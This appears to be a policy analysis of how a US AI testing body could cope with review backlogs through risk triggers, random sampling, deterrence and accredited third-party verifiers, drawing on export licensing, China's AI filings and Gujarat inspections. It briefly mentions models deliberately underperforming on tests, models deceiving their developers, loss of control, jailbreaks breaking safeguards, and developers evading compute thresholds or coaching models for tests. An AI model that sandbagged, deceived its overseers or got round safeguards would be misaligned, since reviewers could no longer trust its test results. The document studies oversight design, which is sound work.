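The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which like CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, decides whether companies may export sensitive technology such as advanced chips. It has 90 days to decide on an application or refer it to the president. If BIS misses that deadline, the exporter still has to wait for approval before shipping.

The average BIS review took 38 days in 2023 and 62 days in 2025, according to a July 2026 letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Warren attributed major delays partly to the Commerce Department's loss of about 20 percent of its staff.

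Little's law gives a rough estimate of the queue. BIS processed nearly 38,000 applications in fiscal 2023, so at 38 days each it had about 4,000 in progress at any time (38,000 × 38 ÷ 365). Warren's letter also reports a 20 percent drop in applications processed. If that drop is from the 2023 level, the 62-day average implies a queue of about 5,200.

Exporters describe much longer waits. In CSIS's early 2026 survey, *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, 56 percent of respondents reported average review times above 180 days, and only 22 percent reported averages within the legal limit. More than half had lost business because of the delays. Only 31 people gave substantive answers, mostly from large semiconductor companies, and those with bad experiences may have been more likely to reply. The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness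 with China* (2026) similarly found that 31 percent of its respondents had licences pending for one to two years.

The official average may also be too low. If it counts only the applications that BIS has finished, as processing times usually do, an application that has sat untouched for 18 months doesn't raise it. An AI testing body that published its average review time could have the same problem, and would do better to also report how long unfinished reviews had been waiting.

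Staff shortages explain only part of the backlog. Early in the Trump administration, officials told licensing officers to suspend all processing, and the pause lasted months, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. If BIS could process 10 percent more applications than it received, it would need ten months to clear the backlog from a one-month pause.

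Several exporters told CSIS that their applications for China seemed stuck at the last stage, waiting for policy guidance from the bureau's leaders. Companies that listed China as a main market reported a median review time of 210 days, compared with 135 for the others. Adding licensing officers wouldn't release an application that a senior official is holding. It might speed up the other applications, since 135 days is still well over the limit, but that median comes from only seven companies.

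Earlier growth in staff did not prevent the backlog either. GAO, Congress's watchdog, found that funded positions at BIS rose from 403 to 585 between fiscal 2013 and 2024, while its funding roughly doubled. The bureau had not assessed how many people it would need in the long term as its workload grew.

Long queues also favour applicants with good connections. Several companies in the CSIS survey had hired law firms with personal ties to BIS officials just to find out where their applications stood. A small AI developer waiting for a review could be at a similar disadvantage compared with OpenAI or Google, whose staff deal with CAISI regularly.

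A developer could reasonably cite all this in favour of OpenAI's review deadline, which would at least stop an understaffed or unwilling agency from holding a model indefinitely. Export licensing offers little support for a deadline that has no consequence when missed. In April 2026 two members of Congress introduced a bill that would direct BIS to decide within 90 days, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Issa Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Address Historic Backlog*. BIS already has a 90-day limit, so the bill's requirements for reports to Congress and an audit of the licensing process may do more to shorten the wait.

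## Reviewing only the models that trip a risk trigger

A testing body can shorten its queue by giving full reviews only to the models most likely to be dangerous. It runs a quick check, or screen, on every model and fully reviews those that meet a measurable condition, called a risk trigger. The others are released after the screen alone. Doctors look for some cancers in a similar way, giving many people a quick test and doing biopsies only on the few whose results look suspicious.

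### A worked example

Suppose developers release 100 models in a year, and five of them are dangerous. The screen catches 80 percent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of the other 95. All figures in this example are assumptions.

full reviews = (5 × 0.8) + (95 × 0.1) = 4 + 9.5 = 13.5

One dangerous model gets through. About 30 percent of the flagged models are dangerous, compared with 1.2 percent of those that pass.

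If the screen takes two staff days per model and a full review takes 10 person-weeks, this system would take 175 person-weeks a year. Fully reviewing all 100 models would take 1,000 person-weeks. By the earlier estimate, CAISI has about 225 person-weeks a year even with a $10 million budget, so it could run this system now.

The cost of the one miss depends on which model the screen misses. Suppose four of the dangerous models would each cause $100 million of damage and the fifth would cause $10 billion. If the screen is equally likely to miss any of them, a miss has an 80 percent chance of costing $100 million and a 20 percent chance of costing $10 billion. The average is about $2.1 billion, but because most misses cost far less, a testing body could run the screen for several years, see only the smaller accidents, and wrongly conclude that it worked well.

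A more sensitive screen misses less but usually raises more false alarms:

| Dangerous models caught | Safe models flagged | Full reviews | Dangerous models missed | Person-weeks of work | Average harm from misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 5% | 7.8 | 2 | 118 | $4.2 billion |
| 80% | 10% | 13.5 | 1 | 175 | $2.1 billion |
| 90% | 20% | 23.5 | 0.5 | 275 | $1.0 billion |
| 95% | 30% | 33.3 | 0.25 | 373 | $0.5 billion |

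Going from 80 to 90 percent adds ten full reviews. At $50,000 each for staff and compute, they cost $500,000 and prevent about $1 billion of harm on average. They would still prevent more harm than they cost if the harm were a thousand times smaller. Delaying 9.5 more safe models would also cost developers money, but the cost would have to be about $110 million per model to cancel out the benefit.

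Staff time is the tighter limit. With $15 million, CAISI has 315 person-weeks, which is enough for the 90 percent screen but not the 95 percent one.

The example also assumes that a full review always finds the danger and that the developer then fixes it. If full reviews found only 80 percent of the dangers, the two stages together would catch 64 percent (0.8 × 0.8), or about three of the five dangerous models.

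### Training compute

Developers plan a model's training compute before they start, so a trigger based on it gives reviewers early notice. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 FLOP or learning that it will. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Jay Obernolte, would set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

In Europe, the developer of a model that crosses the threshold must assess and reduce the model's risks. Under the American bill, the developer would have to publish a report on the model by the time it launched, and the largest developers would also have to hire licensed auditors. Neither threshold automatically sends a model to government testers, but a testing body could use either one to choose which models to review.

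A fixed compute threshold catches more models every year, as the forecasts above show. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice assumed that its rules on systemic risk would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they warned that hundreds of models could soon exceed 10^25 FLOP. They suggested raising the threshold, giving developers a quick way to contest it, or measuring capability as well as compute.

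The same threshold can also miss dangerous models. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) describe several ways to get a more capable model from less training compute in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*. One is distillation, in which a large model generates data to train a smaller one. They estimate that reusing models in this way can reduce the compute needed by up to about 90 percent. At that rate, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, well under the American threshold, could match one trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP without such reuse.

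The EU AI Act's recitals partly close this gap by counting the compute used to generate synthetic training data. The FRONTIER Act counts fine-tuning (further training on specialised data) and reinforcement learning, but doesn't mention the compute used to train a larger "teacher" model.

The bill would let the Commerce Department raise the 10^26 FLOP threshold but not lower it. If better training methods made models trained with 10^25 FLOP dangerous, officials would need a new law to cover them.

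*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers instead of particular models, so that a company couldn't escape the rules by making a model slightly smaller. But this approach could miss a small company that adapts a powerful open-weight model. It also does little to help reviewers choose among the many models each large developer releases.

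### Capability scores

A capability score measures danger more directly. The main American example is the classified cyber benchmark under Executive Order 14409. According to The Next Web's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026), officials share the threshold with developers only "as appropriate", although OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft of the framework. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed which models the framework covers as unknown.

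Officials can't score a model they haven't run, so this kind of screen needs at least brief access to every model. That may be why the NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The official didn't name the companies taking part in the voluntary programme. A developer that stays out of the programme avoids the screen.

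A secret threshold is harder for developers to design around, but it also makes it harder for them to plan, and outsiders can't check whether officials apply it consistently. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) suggests a compromise based on export controls. For decades, the US government published the encryption key lengths that triggered its rules but classified its methods of assessment. For AI, it could publish a compute or capability threshold and keep the detailed tests secret. Developers could still stay just below the published threshold, so De Mooy would pair it with other checks, including incident reports and tests for dangerous abilities.

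### Why models are hard to screen cheaply

A test with a small token budget tends to understate what a model can do. In AISI's tests, a larger budget lengthened the most capable models' time horizon on cyber tasks about sevenfold. If officials consider a 10-hour horizon with the larger budget dangerous but screen with the smaller budget, they have to set the trigger at about 1.4 hours. Weaker models may gain much less from extra tokens, so a trigger that low would also flag many that could never reach 10 hours.

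The gap also changes from one generation of models to the next, so officials can't correct for it just once. *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) reports tests by the security company XBOW, whose head of AI, Albert Ziegler, said that cheaper models given more time can now "leapfrog the big frontier model". Six months earlier, extra time hadn't helped such models because they got lost on long tasks. A screen calibrated on the older models would have underestimated the newer ones.

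Running a model with more compute can also make up for less training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute to run a model can save about 99 percent of its training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP could then perform like one trained with 10^26, though only on some tasks and at a much higher price per answer. An attacker with one valuable target might be willing to pay that price.

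Testing one agent at a time can miss what a group can do. According to Johnson, Anthropic had agents search 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. Agents working separately found 21 flaws, while a coordinated group found 266. The group used about four times as many tokens (27 million versus 6.5 million), which probably doesn't explain most of the gap. De Mooy argues that neither a compute figure nor a single model's cyber score captures the risk from agents that share tools and information.

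The EU's code of practice addresses this problem in full assessments but largely leaves it open in screening. In a full assessment, developers must get at least as much out of a model as the relevant attackers could, for example by adjusting its tools and compute, and must guard against models that deliberately underperform. Between full assessments, developers run lighter tests at set trigger points, such as a certain amount of training compute. The code exempts these lighter tests from the rules on getting the most out of a model, even though their results can lead to a full assessment.

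### Changes to a model that has passed review

Reviewers need a rule for when a change to a model they have already tested is big enough to require another test. The FRONTIER Act defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its examples are letting customers fine-tune the model, releasing the model's weights and adding a feature. The definition is rather circular, because someone has to judge the risk before knowing whether an assessment is required. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write clearer criteria.

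The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires developers that sign it to reopen a model's assessment if the case for its safety no longer holds, for example because of further training, new tools or more compute at the time of use. If the developer made the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model. It must also update its report on its most capable models every six months, with some exceptions. The developer decides whether a change is material, so the trigger for reassessment depends heavily on its judgement and honesty.

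Pistillo and Villalobos propose a numerical rule for fine-tuning. It would count towards a compute threshold only if it used more than 15 percent of the original training compute, either at once or in total. They get this figure from a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's error to its training compute. In their version, error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.15. They consider a 2 percent fall in error the smallest reliable improvement, and it requires:

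0.98^(−1 ÷ 0.15) ≈ 1.144, or 14.4 percent more compute

Adding up successive rounds of fine-tuning stops a developer from splitting a large change into many small ones. But the formula concerns average error on text, and a model could get much better at writing exploits while its average error barely changed. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with only 0.1 to 1 percent of the original compute.

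### Lighter duties for similar models and planned changes

The EU's code also reduces the work on models that closely resemble one already found safe. The developer starts with a "safe reference model", normally one that has been through a full assessment with acceptable results. A new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a given risk if it meets three conditions:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause that kind of harm.
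2. It scores no higher than the reference model on light benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities, apart from negligible differences or small gains that don't materially raise the risk.
3. The developer knows of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would materially raise the risk.

If the model qualifies, the developer doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk. If it qualifies for every risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates and the published summary of its report. If the reference model later turns out not to be safe, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

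*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the nonprofit FAR.AI, gives the example of Anthropic training Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If Anthropic shows that Opus, the most capable, is safe and gives the other two similar safeguards, it has little extra to do for them. A testing body could save a lot of time by applying the same rule. In the GPT-5.6 family, for instance, Sol would need a full review, but Terra and Luna would not if they scored no higher than Sol on any relevant test. The Cyber version probably wouldn't be exempt, given its security training.

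One weakness of the rule is that a model that was on the market before the code came out in July 2025 can serve as a reference without a full assessment, as long as the developer knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable. Another is that the comparison relies on lightweight benchmarks, which may miss the same abilities that other quick tests miss.

American rules for medical devices reduce repeat reviews by letting the regulator approve some changes in advance. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance for AI software, the plan should describe the changes the maker intends to make, how it will carry out and test each one, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can introduce those changes without a new application.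 For example, a plan might let a company retrain its chest X-ray software on scans from more hospitals, provided the software still detects at least an agreed share of tumours.

A developer of general-purpose models could agree on a similar plan with CAISI. The developer might be free to release monthly updates as long as the model's scores on cyber and biology tests stayed below agreed limits, but have to return for review before adding tools that let the model act on its own. This would suit the frequent small updates that inflate the high arrival rate. It would work less well than it does for X-ray software, which has one job and a clear measure of failure, because the developer of a general-purpose model can't list every ability that its planned changes might produce.

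### Incidents after release

A real-world incident can expose dangers that every earlier screen missed. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had happened. The term covers theft of a model's weights, loss of control, certain cases of a model deceiving its developer, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident.

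The European code sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents by type of harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Serious incidents and near misses can also reopen a model's assessment, even if they involved a different but similar model. Near misses are especially useful triggers because reviewers can act before anyone is hurt.

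But a developer may not know that its model was used in an attack, since attackers rarely explain how they did it. European law is also unclear about what developers must report. The AI Act defines a "serious incident" for AI systems (products built around models) but not for the models themselves, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*.

The most prominent case so far involved no agreed trigger. In June 2026 the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic's models three days after the launch of Fable 5, partly because of a suspected jailbreak, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. The shutdown lasted 19 days. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the system that produced it "arbitrary" and "post-hoc". With a written trigger, Anthropic would have known what to expect, but the trigger would have to require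 more than the existence of a jailbreak. AISI broke the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot within hours that spring, so a trigger that required only a jailbreak might flag nearly every model.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office. That would be enough time for a six-week review if reviewers started almost at once. Downloaded copies of an open-weight model can't be recalled, so for those models an incident trigger mostly helps reviewers prepare for the next release.

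### When the screen becomes the real review

Triggers let reviewers spend their time on the models more likely to be dangerous. In the worked example, a flagged model is about 25 times as likely to be dangerous as one that passes. If reviewers instead divided the same 175 person-weeks equally among all 100 models, each model would get fewer than nine staff days, too few to test thoroughly for dangerous abilities.

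However, 86 or 87 of the 100 models get no review beyond the screen. Their developers have good reason to focus on passing it, and customers may take "not covered" to mean "safe", even if the screen tested only for hacking.

An overloaded testing body may also be tempted to adjust the trigger to fit its staff. If releases tripled to 300 a year, the same screen would send about 40 models to full review, and the total work would rise to 525 person-weeks. Officials could reduce that work by quietly raising the trigger's threshold. If the threshold is classified, outsiders couldn't tell whether officials had raised it because the risk had fallen or because they had run out of reviewers.

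Using several triggers together misses fewer dangerous models but flags more safe ones. Suppose a compute trigger catches half of the dangerous models and a capability test catches 80 percent. If their errors are unrelated, the two together catch 90 percent. If each wrongly flags 10 percent of safe models, together they flag 19 percent. In practice their misses are probably related, because both could miss a small distilled model that performs well only with a large token budget.

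Officials also wouldn't know the screen's catch rate, which the example assumes is 80 percent. Full reviews of flagged models would show how many alarms were false. To estimate how many dangerous models got through, reviewers would also have to examine some of the models that passed.

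## Reviewing a random sample

To learn what a screen misses, reviewers could fully review a random sample of the models that passed it. They could also randomly sample the claims in a developer's safety report or the test questions for one model, though each kind of sample supports different conclusions.

| What reviewers sample | What the results can show | What they leave open |
| --- | --- | --- |
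| Models | Roughly what share of all models is dangerous | Whether a particular unreviewed model is dangerous |
| Claims in a safety report | How far to trust the developer's account | Risks that the developer left out of the report |
| Test questions or tasks | How the model would do on the whole set | How it would do on tasks unlike those in the set |

### What a sample can find

Suppose developers release 15 models in a year, one is dangerous, and reviewers have time for five. If they choose at random, they have a one in three chance of reviewing the dangerous one. If a full review finds a danger 80 percent of the time, the chance of catching it falls to 27 percent. With two dangerous models among the 15, reviewers would pick at least one 57 percent of the time.

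If reviewers check five of 15 models at random and find none dangerous, they still know little about the other ten. Even if five of the 15 were dangerous, a random sample of five would include none of them 8 percent of the time. The reviewers therefore couldn't rule out, at 95 percent confidence, that half of the unreviewed models were dangerous.

For larger samples there is a convenient rule. Suppose each of n independent trials has the same chance p of revealing a problem, and none does. The highest p that fits this result at 95 percent confidence is given by:

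(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 30 clean trials, the failure rate could still be 10 percent. The trials have to be independent, though. If a tester sends a model 300 slightly reworded versions of one question, the result is closer to one trial than to 300.

Checking a claim takes less work than reviewing a model, so reviewers can check some claims from every developer. Suppose a safety report makes 200 checkable claims, such as a benchmark score or the number of hours that outside experts spent attacking the model. If ten are false and reviewers check 20 at random, they have a 66 percent chance of finding at least one false claim. If only one is false, the chance is 10 percent. If each check takes three staff days, checking five claims for each of 15 models would take 45 person-weeks, about as much work as four or five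 full reviews of 10 person-weeks each. But reviewers would need the developer's logs and the right version of the model to check many claims.

When reviewing a single model, testers nearly always work with a sample of possible tasks, and they can use tools such as optstop to determine when the sample is large enough. The choice of tasks to sample from is a bigger worry, because a random sample of easy hacking exercises doesn't measure how the model handles harder ones, however precise the estimate.

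### Why factory methods fit badly

Manufacturers have long used acceptance sampling, in which a buyer inspects part of a delivery and then accepts or rejects all of it. A buyer of 10,000 screws might inspect 300 and accept the delivery if none of those is faulty. A delivery with 1 percent faulty screws would pass this check about 5 percent of the time. For a million screws, the buyer would still need to inspect only about 300, because the precision of the check depends mainly on the sample size.

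Random sampling works well for screws because they are numerous and similar, and a few bad ones do little damage. Frontier models are few, so a sample would have to include nearly all of them. If one of 15 were dangerous, reviewers would have to review all 15 to be 95 percent sure of including it, since a random sample of 14 would have only a 93 percent chance. The models also differ in their training data, training methods and safeguards, so reviewers can infer little about one developer's model from a clean review of another's.

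Missing a dangerous model also does much more harm than missing a faulty screw. A buyer can tolerate 1 percent of screws being faulty. If 1 percent of released models each caused $10 billion of damage, the average cost would be $100 million per model released.

Acceptance sampling is better suited to small updates. If a developer updates a model that has passed review every month, and each update makes the same kind of change, reviewers might reasonably test three of the year's 12 updates.

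### Random reviews as a deterrent

Random reviews can also change how developers behave before anyone draws a model. Game theorists study this in the inspection game, in which one player decides whether to break a rule and the other decides whether to check. Say a developer gains g by cutting corners. Reviewers pick its model with probability q, a review detects the violation with probability d, and the penalty is F. A developer that cares only about money complies when:

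q × d × F > g

Suppose skipping a month of safety testing is worth €20 million to the developer. Reviewers pick five models out of 15 and detect 80 percent of violations. The penalty then has to exceed €75 million:

€20 million ÷ (1/3 × 0.8) = €75 million

The EU can fine large companies up to 3 percent of turnover, so only a company with a turnover of at least €2.5 billion could be fined €75 million. A start-up with a turnover of €100 million could be fined at most €15 million. Its expected fine would be €4 million, so it would still profit from cutting corners. CAISI can't fine anyone, so a developer that cut corners would risk little from a CAISI review beyond bad publicity and lost customers.

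Developers must also be unable to predict which models reviewers will pick. If a developer knew early that its next model was exempt, the prospect of review would not deter it. The best time for the draw is probably after the developer has signed its safety report but before release. A developer that releases more models is more likely to have at least one reviewed. If it releases five a year and each has a one in three chance of review, that likelihood is 87 percent.

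The review also has to be good enough to find the violation. The same staff could review all 15 models at a third of the depth. If that cut the detection rate from 80 to 40 percent, q × d would rise from 0.27 to 0.4 and deterrence would improve. If the rate fell to 20 percent, q × d would fall to 0.2 and deterrence would get worse.

The regulator's own incentives can undermine the system. If every developer complied, reviews would find nothing and a busy official would be tempted to stop them, after which developers could safely cut corners again. In the standard version of the game, the players settle into a pattern where developers cheat just often enough to make a review worth its cost. If a review costs €50,000 and catching a violation is worth €1 million to the regulator, developers cheat about 6 percent of the time:

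€50,000 ÷ (0.8 × €1 million) = 6.25 percent

A higher fine doesn't change that percentage, because the regulator responds by reviewing less often. The regulator can avoid this by committing in advance to a fixed review rate and keeping to it even when it finds nothing.

Deterrence works only on violations that a developer commits knowingly. It doesn't prevent a developer that tests carefully from overlooking a dangerous ability.

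### China's registration of AI services

China's regulator handles hundreds of AI services a year by having developers test their own products on random samples. Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to assess their services and file them with the national internet regulator. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) describes the system as approval before market entry. A company that doesn't complete the filing may be unable to launch, or have to withdraw its service and pay a fine. In extreme cases, the individuals responsible face criminal liability.

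*关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), the latest notice from the Cyberspace Administration of China, reports that 1,245 services had completed a full filing by October 31, 2026. Another 955 applications, which use a model that someone has already filed, had registered with local offices. There were 748 full filings at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The regulator therefore completed 497 in ten months, or about 50 a month. CAISI took until May 2026 to complete its first 40 or so evaluations.

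The developers' tests follow a national standard that took effect on November 1, 2025. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation published by a Georgetown University think tank, gives these minimum samples and pass marks:

| What the tester samples | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers to risky questions, judged by people | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions, judged by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
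| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |
| Training data, judged by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, judged by software | 10% of the data of each type | 98% acceptable |

The risky questions come from a bank of at least 2,000, which must cover 31 risks and be updated every month. The risks include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, discrimination, and disclosing trade secrets. Under the standard, testers also use samples to check developers' claims. For example, they pick at least 10 percent of a developer's contracts for buying training data and check that each is valid.

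ChinaTalk's *China’s GenAI Content Security Standard* explains that developers ran the tests themselves under the current standard's 2024 predecessor, which was not legally binding. Pi and colleagues say the current standard works in practice as a benchmark for compliance.

The samples are large enough for their purpose. A model that would answer 88 percent of a very large question bank acceptably has about a 3 percent chance of reaching the 90 percent pass mark on a random sample of 1,000 questions. A model that would answer 92 percent acceptably has about a 1 percent chance of failing. But a developer that runs its own test could draw a new sample whenever its model failed. With 20 independent draws, the 88 percent model would have about a 45 percent chance of passing at least once.

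Officials also do some testing themselves, which makes this kind of cheating riskier. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by Bit Wise, describes the process based on interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. Companies submitted their test results, question sets and lists of blocked keywords, and gave officials accounts to try the model before launch. If officials were dissatisfied, the company adjusted the model and officials tested it again, sometimes several times. Some of the lawyers said the regulator had outsourced these tests.

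Euronews (2024), citing the Financial Times, reported that the officials focused on models' answers to questions about politics and President Xi Jinping. One company failed the first round for unclear reasons and had to guess what to change.

Although developers did most of the work, the regulator had trouble keeping up. One lawyer told Bit Wise that the regulator was considering a full review for only the riskier models. Waiting times may have improved since. In February 2026 Beijing officials said they had cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). If filings took that long nationwide, about 100 services would be in the process at any time.

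Faster review is somewhat less reliable. Pi and colleagues doubt that officials can fully verify the detailed documents they receive. Developers can also prepare their models for a predictable test. TelecomLive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes agencies that coach chatbots for the 2,000-question test. A model trained this way may do well on the test but worse with real users.

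The Chinese method would also be a poor way to test for the dangers that concern CAISI and AISI. Its 31 risks don't specifically include skill at hacking or help with biological weapons, and its pass marks are too lenient for such dangers. If a model refuses 95 percent of dangerous requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 20 times has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one answer.

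### Random inspections in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat compared random inspections with inspections that officials chose themselves. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, worked with the state's pollution regulator, which had too few inspectors to visit every plant as often as the rules required. (The same economists also ran a separate experiment on private pollution auditors in Gujarat.)

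J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary by the research network that hosted the project, describes an experiment on 960 highly polluting plants in three districts. The researchers randomly assigned 481 plants to get extra inspections and left the other 479 under the usual system. Each plant in the first group got at least one inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66 percent chance of another in each later quarter, or about three inspections a year. The regulator could not choose which plants in the group got the extra visits.

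The extra visits more than doubled the number of inspections, but Duflo and colleagues found that compliance rose only slightly. Inspectors found fewer extreme violators at randomly chosen plants than at plants chosen by officials. Under the usual system, half the plants got less than one inspection a year, while those that officials expected to be the dirtiest might get ten. The extra inspections therefore went largely to plants that officials had sensibly been inspecting rarely.

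To separate the effect of more inspections from the effect of random selection, the researchers modeled how the regulator chose plants and fitted the model to the experiment. In their simulations, inspections that officials targeted cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That figure depends on the model's assumptions, since the experiment didn't directly compare equal numbers of each. Officials targeted this well despite having poor information about pollution, and the researchers concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

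The inspection game suggests another possible reason for the weak effect. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or cut off its power, but it had wide discretion over when to do so. If moderate violators expected to escape these costly punishments, an extra inspection would have given them little reason to clean up.

AI testers may be worse at targeting than Gujarat's inspectors were. Inspectors can learn over years how a factory operates, but a new AI model may have abilities that no earlier model had. Targeting probably still works better than random selection, but testers should be less confident about which models they can safely skip.

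### Combining random and targeted reviews

The earlier screening example gives a rough idea of how to divide the work. A screen that caught 80 percent of dangerous models took 175 person-weeks a year, including full reviews of the flagged models, and let one dangerous model through among the 86 or 87 that passed. With another 100 person-weeks, reviewers could choose between two improvements:

- They could give ten of the passed models a full review at random, which would find the dangerous one about 12 percent of the time.
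- They could use the screen that catches 90 percent, which would find an extra 0.5 dangerous models a year on average.

The better screen finds about four times as many dangerous models for the same work. But this comparison assumes that reviewers know each screen's catch rate.

Measuring that rate with random reviews takes a long time. With $15 million, CAISI has 315 person-weeks. If it kept the 80 percent screen, it could use the remaining 140 person-weeks for 14 random reviews a year. After three years and 42 clean reviews, as many as 7 percent or so of passed models could still be dangerous under the 3 ÷ n rule, or about six a year. The screen catches four a year, so its real catch rate could be as low as 40 percent. The models would also have changed by then, so the early reviews might be poor evidence of how well the current screen works.

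If CAISI used the 90 percent screen instead, it would have 40 person-weeks left, enough for four random reviews a year. These reviews would rarely find a missed danger, but finding even one would be strong evidence that the screen was worse than officials thought. They would also give developers whose models passed the screen some reason to keep testing properly, provided there was a penalty.

The passed models don't all need the same chance of review. Reviewers could favour those that scored just below the trigger, or those from developers with a record of false claims. They would need to record each model's chance of selection and weight the results by it, to keep the riskier models from distorting the estimate for the whole group. Every model should have some chance of selection, because a developer that knew its model was exempt could cut corners freely.

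## Delegating reviews to accredited third parties

A government short of reviewers can license outsiders to do the reviewing. Governments already do this with medical devices and aircraft, and several American proposals from 2026 would extend the practice to AI. The capacity this adds depends on how much of the outsiders' work officials feel they have to repeat and where the outsiders find their staff.

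### How delegation divides the work

The government sets criteria for a good review and licenses evaluators that can meet them. The evaluators then review developers and report what they find. The government checks the evaluators, usually by repeating some of their reviews, and takes licences away from those that do poor work.

| Work | Who does it |
| --- | --- |
| Defining acceptable risk and licensing evaluators | Government |
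| Running tests, reading transcripts, interviewing the developer's staff | Evaluator |
| Repeating a sample of reviews | Government |
| Classified tests | Government, or research centres with security clearances |
| Deciding whether to restrict a model | Government |

Classified tests are hard to hand over, because most private evaluators probably lack the cleared staff and secure buildings to run them.

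The repeated reviews largely determine how much time the government saves. With $15 million, CAISI has about 315 person-weeks a year, enough for 15 reviews of 20 person-weeks. Suppose it delegates them, spends 45 person-weeks a year on licensing and one person-week reading each report, and repeats a share b of the reviews in full. These are assumptions. The number of reviews it can oversee is then:

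(315 − 45) ÷ (1 + 20b)

| Share of reviews that CAISI repeats | Reviews it can oversee in a year |
| --- | --- |
| None | 270 |
| 10% | 90 |
| 20% | 54 |
| 50% | 24 |
| All | 12 |

If CAISI repeated one in five of the evaluators' reviews, it could oversee more than three times as many reviews as it could do alone. If it repeated more than about 80 percent, it could complete more reviews without the evaluators.

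### Auditors and verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026, would require two kinds of outside review from developers above its compute threshold, and the largest developers would need both.

| | Annual audit | Ongoing verification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers covered | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
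| Main question | Did the developer follow its own safety framework? | Are its framework, governance and safeguards good enough? |
| Reviewer | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer; no licence needed | An independent verification organisation (IVO) licensed by the Commerce Department |
| Reports | Once a year | At least every six months |

A model is "good enough" if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. No benchmark can determine that, so a verifier would need judgement as well as technical skill.

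To get a licence, an organisation would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan covering its tests, methods and staff qualifications. Commerce would have to revoke the licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier showed that it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to act. If there were only two or three verifiers, officials might hesitate to revoke a licence because doing so could leave several developers without a verifier.

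The Commerce Department could order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce a verifier's findings. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who would decide whether to suspend or restrict the model. According to Rep. Trahan's office, a final order would expire after 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding.

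The verifiers would review companies, and the bill doesn't require them to test each model before release. If six companies met the higher threshold, they would together need at least 12 reports a year, whether they released 15 models or 150. That would keep the workload manageable, but a dangerous model could be released between reports. The bill partly addresses this by giving a verifier seven days to file a supplemental report once it determines that an earlier finding no longer holds.

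The bill's timetable only partly allows for a shortage of verifiers. Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. The largest developers would then have to hire a verifier within a year of the day Commerce first licensed one "with capacity to accept an engagement". If nobody qualified, the requirement would never take effect. But licensing a single verifier with room for one client would start the one-year period for every developer already above the threshold, and a developer that couldn't find a verifier in time could face penalties of up to $1 million a day. The bill would also require GAO to report every year on how many verifiers there are and whether they can meet demand.

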